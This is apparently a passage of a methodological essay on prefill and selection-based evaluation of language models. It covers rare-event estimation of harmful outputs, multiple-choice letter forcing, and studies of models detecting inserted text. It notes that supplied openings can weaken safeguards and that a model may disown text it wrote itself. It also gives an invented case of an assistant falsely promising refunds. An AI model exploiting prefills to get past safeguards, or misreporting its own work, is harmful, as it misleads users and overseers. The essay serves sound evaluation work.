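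Conditioning averages the exponential of the reward, so a rare large reward can dominate. The earlier example offers a choice between a safe 50 and a one-in-100 chance of 100. With $\beta=10$ and both actions equally likely at first, conditioning chooses the gamble 60 per cent of the time and earns 20.7 on average. Reinforcement learning that tries actions in the real environment chooses it less than 1 per cent of the time and earns 49.6, because it averages the rewards themselves and so counts the 99 in 100 gambles that fail, which conditioning gives almost no weight.

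### Choosing between them

Inserting words takes only one continuation, but it requires being able to write in the model's turn, which some commercial models no longer allow. Selecting outputs can take many attempts for each success. Muennighoff and colleagues needed an average of 655 tries at their tightest length limit. Training moves this work to the developer, who does it once, and afterwards the model already favours the wanted kind of text.

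Selection is more reliable if there's a good way to check the result, as in programming with a thorough set of tests. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If it succeeds one time in 1,000, the chance is only 2 per cent, and inserting a helpful word first may be the only practical option. The two methods work well together. Inserting a word that doubles the success rate from one in ten to one in five raises the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts from 88 to 99 per cent.

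When the answers can't be checked, people often take a vote, as Ghosal and colleagues did. This helps if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always pick the wrong one. Inserting doubt could help with such a problem, but the tests with "Wait" and low confidence tags give no general rule for when it will. Anyone who relies on it should measure the effect on their own model, including on answers that were already right, and measure it again after each round of training.

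Selected text is also more natural, in that the model wrote all of it. Inserted text may be something the model would almost never write, like the 10 per cent tags. This matters little for getting a correct answer, but more if the text is used as training data or as evidence of how the model usually behaves.

Selection also requires that failed attempts do no harm. We can throw away 99 bad essays, but an agent that has sent 99 bad emails can't take them back. For actions like these, we have to select in a simulation or through training that penalizes failures.

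## What does a test that supplies the model's opening words measure?

A tester studying a rare behaviour may have to read thousands of ordinary answers before seeing it once. It's quicker to start the answer with words that might lead to the behaviour and let the model continue. The result is easy to misread, because a behaviour can be common after one opening and still almost never occur in ordinary use.

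Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop's chat assistant sometimes promises a refund the shop doesn't offer. The model opens its answer with "As a special exception" once in 10,000 answers, and 40 per cent of those answers go on to promise the refund. After any other opening, only 0.01 per cent do. On average, a million ordinary answers would divide like this:

| | "As a special exception" | Any other opening | All answers |
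|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| False promises | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Rate | 40% | 0.01% | 0.014% |

A test that supplies the opening gives a reading of 40 per cent. In ordinary use, the rate is 0.014 per cent. Of the 140 false promises, 40 begin with "As a special exception", or 29 per cent. If $h$ is the opening and $b$ the behaviour, the test measures $P(b\mid h)$, and the other two figures are

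$$P(b)=\sum_h p(h)\,P(b\mid h),\qquad P(h\mid b)=\frac{p(h)\,P(b\mid h)}{P(b)}$$

Forcing the opening and conditioning on it give the same result, because nothing in the answer comes before the opening. So 40 per cent is also the correct rate for ordinary answers that happen to begin this way. Reporting it as the rate for all answers would be a mistake, because that rate is almost 3,000 times lower.

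### Which figure to report

A manager needs the overall rate, 0.014 per cent, to estimate how many customers will receive a false promise. Blocking the opening would lower that rate only to 0.010 per cent, so an engineer considering this needs the 29 per cent figure.

The 40 per cent figure is the right one to report when someone other than the model can choose the opening, as developers can with any model that accepts prefills. Supplied openings can weaken a model's safeguards, so a high figure may be a problem in itself. The figure is also useful for studying how well a model recovers from a bad start, even if it rarely makes one.

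Such a test is a poor way to rank models by their behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a second assistant promises the refund 80 per cent of the time after the same opening, but opens that way only once in a million answers. It looks twice as bad in the test, but in ordinary use it gives this opening followed by the false promise 50 times less often. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly points out that if a test scores a fixed set of responses that don't follow the model's own distribution, the measured risk can differ from the risk in deployment, even when the prompts are the same.

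The choice of opening sometimes makes little difference to the result. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced each of the 20 most likely first tokens of an answer. The probability of these tokens fell sharply with rank, but in most of the models the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. In one pretrained model, the share of correct answers fell from 70 per cent after the most likely token to 55 per cent after the twentieth. When the rate is the same after every opening, a test that supplies the opening measures the same rate as one that lets the model choose its own.

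### Estimating the natural rate

At a rate of 0.014 per cent, 10,000 ordinary answers contain 1.4 false promises on average and have a 25 per cent chance of containing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled five safety-trained models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose its most likely token, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times.

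Some of that increase may come from errors by the automated judge that classified the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. One of their techniques has an altered copy of the model, which is more likely to answer harmfully, write the first few tokens before the original model continues. The original model's probability for the rest of the answer cancels from the weight, so only the opening matters:

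$$\hat P(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(h_i)}{q(h_i)}\,b_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $q(h_i)$ is the probability that the test supplies opening $h_i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

With 1,000 weighted answers per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they left out requests that produced no harmful ordinary answers, so the comparison doesn't test the method on the rarest behaviours, where it would be most useful. One of their estimates is five in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

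Weighted estimates can also vary widely from one test to the next. Suppose the shop's tester supplies "As a special exception" in a random half of 1,000 runs and lets the model choose the opening in the rest. About 200 of the 500 supplied openings lead to false promises, each with a weight of 0.0002, while any answer with a different opening has a weight of 2.

In 95 per cent of such tests, none of the answers with other openings contains a false promise, and the estimate is 0.004 per cent, too low by a factor of 3.5. In nearly all the other tests, exactly one does, and the estimate is 0.204 per cent, almost 15 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but hardly any individual test gives one close to the true rate. Running the supplied opening more often wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the openings that weren't supplied.

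*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behaviour without choosing openings in advance. The original model writes every token of many partial answers, which start with equal weights. At intervals, the program groups the answers by how likely they seem to end in the behaviour. It then copies some and drops others until every group has about the same number of answers, and divides each group's total weight equally among them. At the end, it adds up the weights of the answers that show the behaviour. This estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

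They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories, measuring how often a classifier rated the model's continuation of one prompt as toxic. In 1,048,576 stories generated by ordinary sampling, the rate was 1.24 per 100,000. The table gives estimates per 100,000 from repeated runs of 14,336 stories each. Its first row shows the estimates expected from ordinary sampling at that rate.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that gave zero |
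|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues, groups based on toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Liu and colleagues, groups based on internal activity, then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

All the weighted methods gave an estimate of zero far less often than ordinary sampling would, but only the last had a smaller standard deviation. Its standard deviation is still larger than the rate itself, and the improvement is about what you would get from doubling the number of ordinary stories. Toxicity scores are a poor guide early on because a story's first few words seldom show where it is heading, though the network's internal activity may already contain some information about that.

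Liu and colleagues also compare the average estimates with the ordinary rate and report errors as small as 1 per cent. The ordinary rate is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28 per cent, and the comparison can't establish errors that small.

Openings chosen to produce one behaviour may miss related ones. In another test, Liu and colleagues relaxed the definition of toxicity after generating the stories, which raised the ordinary rate to 28.9 per 100,000. They estimated a rate of 12.1 when they reused the stories from Angell and colleagues' method, and 28.5 with one version of their own method.

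Weights also matter when finding out which openings precede a behaviour. In the shop's weighted test, almost every false promise the tester sees begins with "As a special exception", although only 29 per cent of natural ones do. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) treat how probable rare outputs are and what characteristics they have as separate questions. They studied unusually hard-to-read children's stories by sampling from versions of the model's distribution that made such stories more likely, then used weights to recover the natural probabilities.

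All these figures also depend on the prompt. Angell and colleagues rewrote 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, with roughly the same meaning, and found that the rate of harmful answers could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated rate rose from zero to 14 per cent with the most harmful rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such increases, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Estimating a deployed model's natural rate therefore requires a realistic sample of prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies importance sampling to the prompts, favouring those that lead to a rare output.

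### Tests that force an answer letter

In many multiple-choice tests, the software chooses the model's answer using a single token. It shows the model a question with options labelled A to D, compares the probabilities of the four letters as the first token of the answer, and picks the most probable letter. If it rescales those probabilities to add up to one, it is conditioning on the answer beginning with one of those four letters.

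Very few of the model's answers may meet that condition. Suppose a model begins with "A" 1.5 per cent of the time, with "B" 0.5 per cent, and otherwise with "The", usually going on to choose B. The test would give A a probability of 75 per cent because it counts only answers that begin with "A" or "B", even though most of the model's answers are B. The first token can also mislead when it is a letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which begins with "A" but chooses C.

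Supplying an opening that ends in "my answer is:" before reading the answer letter raised Gemma-2-9B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 33.9 to 72.1 per cent. The model's knowledge hadn't changed, so the lower score mostly reflected how it begins its answers. A direct instruction in the prompt raised the score almost as much, to 70.2 per cent.

Supplying the opening words raised average scores across 14 benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model, with Gemma-2-9B gaining the most. The resulting scores often matched those from letting the models answer freely and having another model convert their answers into letters. But on a test of moral decisions, the opening lowered Gemma-7B's score from 77.5 to 64.3 per cent.

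The match between forced and free answers is less relevant to models that reason before answering, because forcing the letter skips the reasoning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that first-token probabilities don't measure how likely such a model is to give a particular final answer.

Surveys of models' values use the same technique. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the 20 most likely first tokens, keeps the valid letters and rescales their probabilities. If no letter probabilities are usable, it assigns every option the same probability. A model that starts its answers with a sentence would look the same as one whose views are evenly divided.

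Showing the options can matter more than forcing the letter. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems with options and without them (free answers). They measured how well each scoring method agreed with whether the free answers were correct, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and in 85 per cent of the disagreements it marked the model right when the free answer was wrong. Having a small language model compare the free answer with the known solution scored 0.97.

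A model can sometimes eliminate wrong options without being able to produce the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25, and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score 10. They also found that several models changed rank when they had to write their own answers, so multiple choice isn't always reliable even for comparing models.

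### When the model notices the insertion

Post-trained models have lower entropy on their own text than on other models' text, and some can report a prefill when asked. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* measured how often models do so, using questions about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. It kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. It then inserted text arguing for the option the model had not chosen into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. The model continued from there and was then asked whether it had written all of its previous text.

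Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of these opposing prefills, depending on their position, and never flagged its own unaltered text. But across models and types of prefill, detection accuracy correlated only weakly (0.08) with the rate of reverting to the usual answer. When the prefill was at the start of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but still followed it in 28 per cent of cases, and reverted without flagging it in 12 per cent.

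The wording of the question affects these figures. Under the strongest prompting tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95 per cent of prefills in its reasoning. Warning models about prefills before they answered increased both detection and false alarms. In a separate test, models that were only asked to continue a conversation containing replaced turns almost never mentioned them. A low rate of unprompted mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect replaced text.

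The measured rate is unbiased for the exact opening supplied, even if the model detects that it didn't write those words, because it would react the same way to identical words of its own. The rate can mislead when testers use one opening to represent many others, such as all the ways a model might begin to misbehave. A model may abandon a bad start that looks foreign but continue one written in its own style, and the test would then make the model look safer than it is.

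In the preference experiments, having another model rewrite the inserted text multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it by four to five, but had little effect on whether Opus 4.5 reverted, which depended mainly on whether the text argued against its usual preference. This gives some reassurance about style, but the result may not hold for serious misconduct, where safety training could make a model back out for other reasons.

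Tests of misconduct are also harder to interpret. When *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* gave Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts in which the assistant had already begun seriously harmful actions, the model disowned the earlier turns 88 per cent of the time. The paper didn't compare these with harmful transcripts that the model had written itself, which are difficult to obtain, so we can't tell how much of the 88 per cent comes from recognising an insertion and how much from rejecting the conduct. A model can also disown its own work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with most of its successful programming transcripts.

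If a model normally does hidden reasoning before it answers, an opening it wrote itself would follow that reasoning. Supplying the same opening without the reasoning gives the network a different prefix, so the measured rate may not apply when the model writes the opening itself.

### What to state with the result

A report of a test with supplied openings should include:

- **The source of the opening.** It should give the exact text and its position, and say whether a person, another model or the tested model wrote it. It should also say how the testers chose it, since the worst of 100 candidates will usually give a higher rate than a typical one.
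- **Its natural probability.** Testers can calculate this by multiplying the model's token probabilities, using the prompt and sampler settings of ordinary use. Long openings need a second figure. If each of 25 tokens has a probability of one half, the exact wording occurs about once in 34 million answers, but the model may express the same idea far more often in other words. Where token probabilities aren't available, testers can sample ordinary answers. If none of 10,000 begins this way, the probability is below about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.
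- **A control with the model's own text.** Testers should cut off some of the model's ordinary answers, reinsert the beginnings with the same software, and let the model continue. The rate of the behaviour should match that in uninterrupted answers, apart from sampling noise. If it doesn't, the procedure has changed something besides the words. In one of the awareness experiments, the software had added hidden tags to the assistant's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign of insertion. The control also shows how often a model disowns text that it really wrote. When the model never produces the relevant kind of text itself, the report should say that this control is missing.
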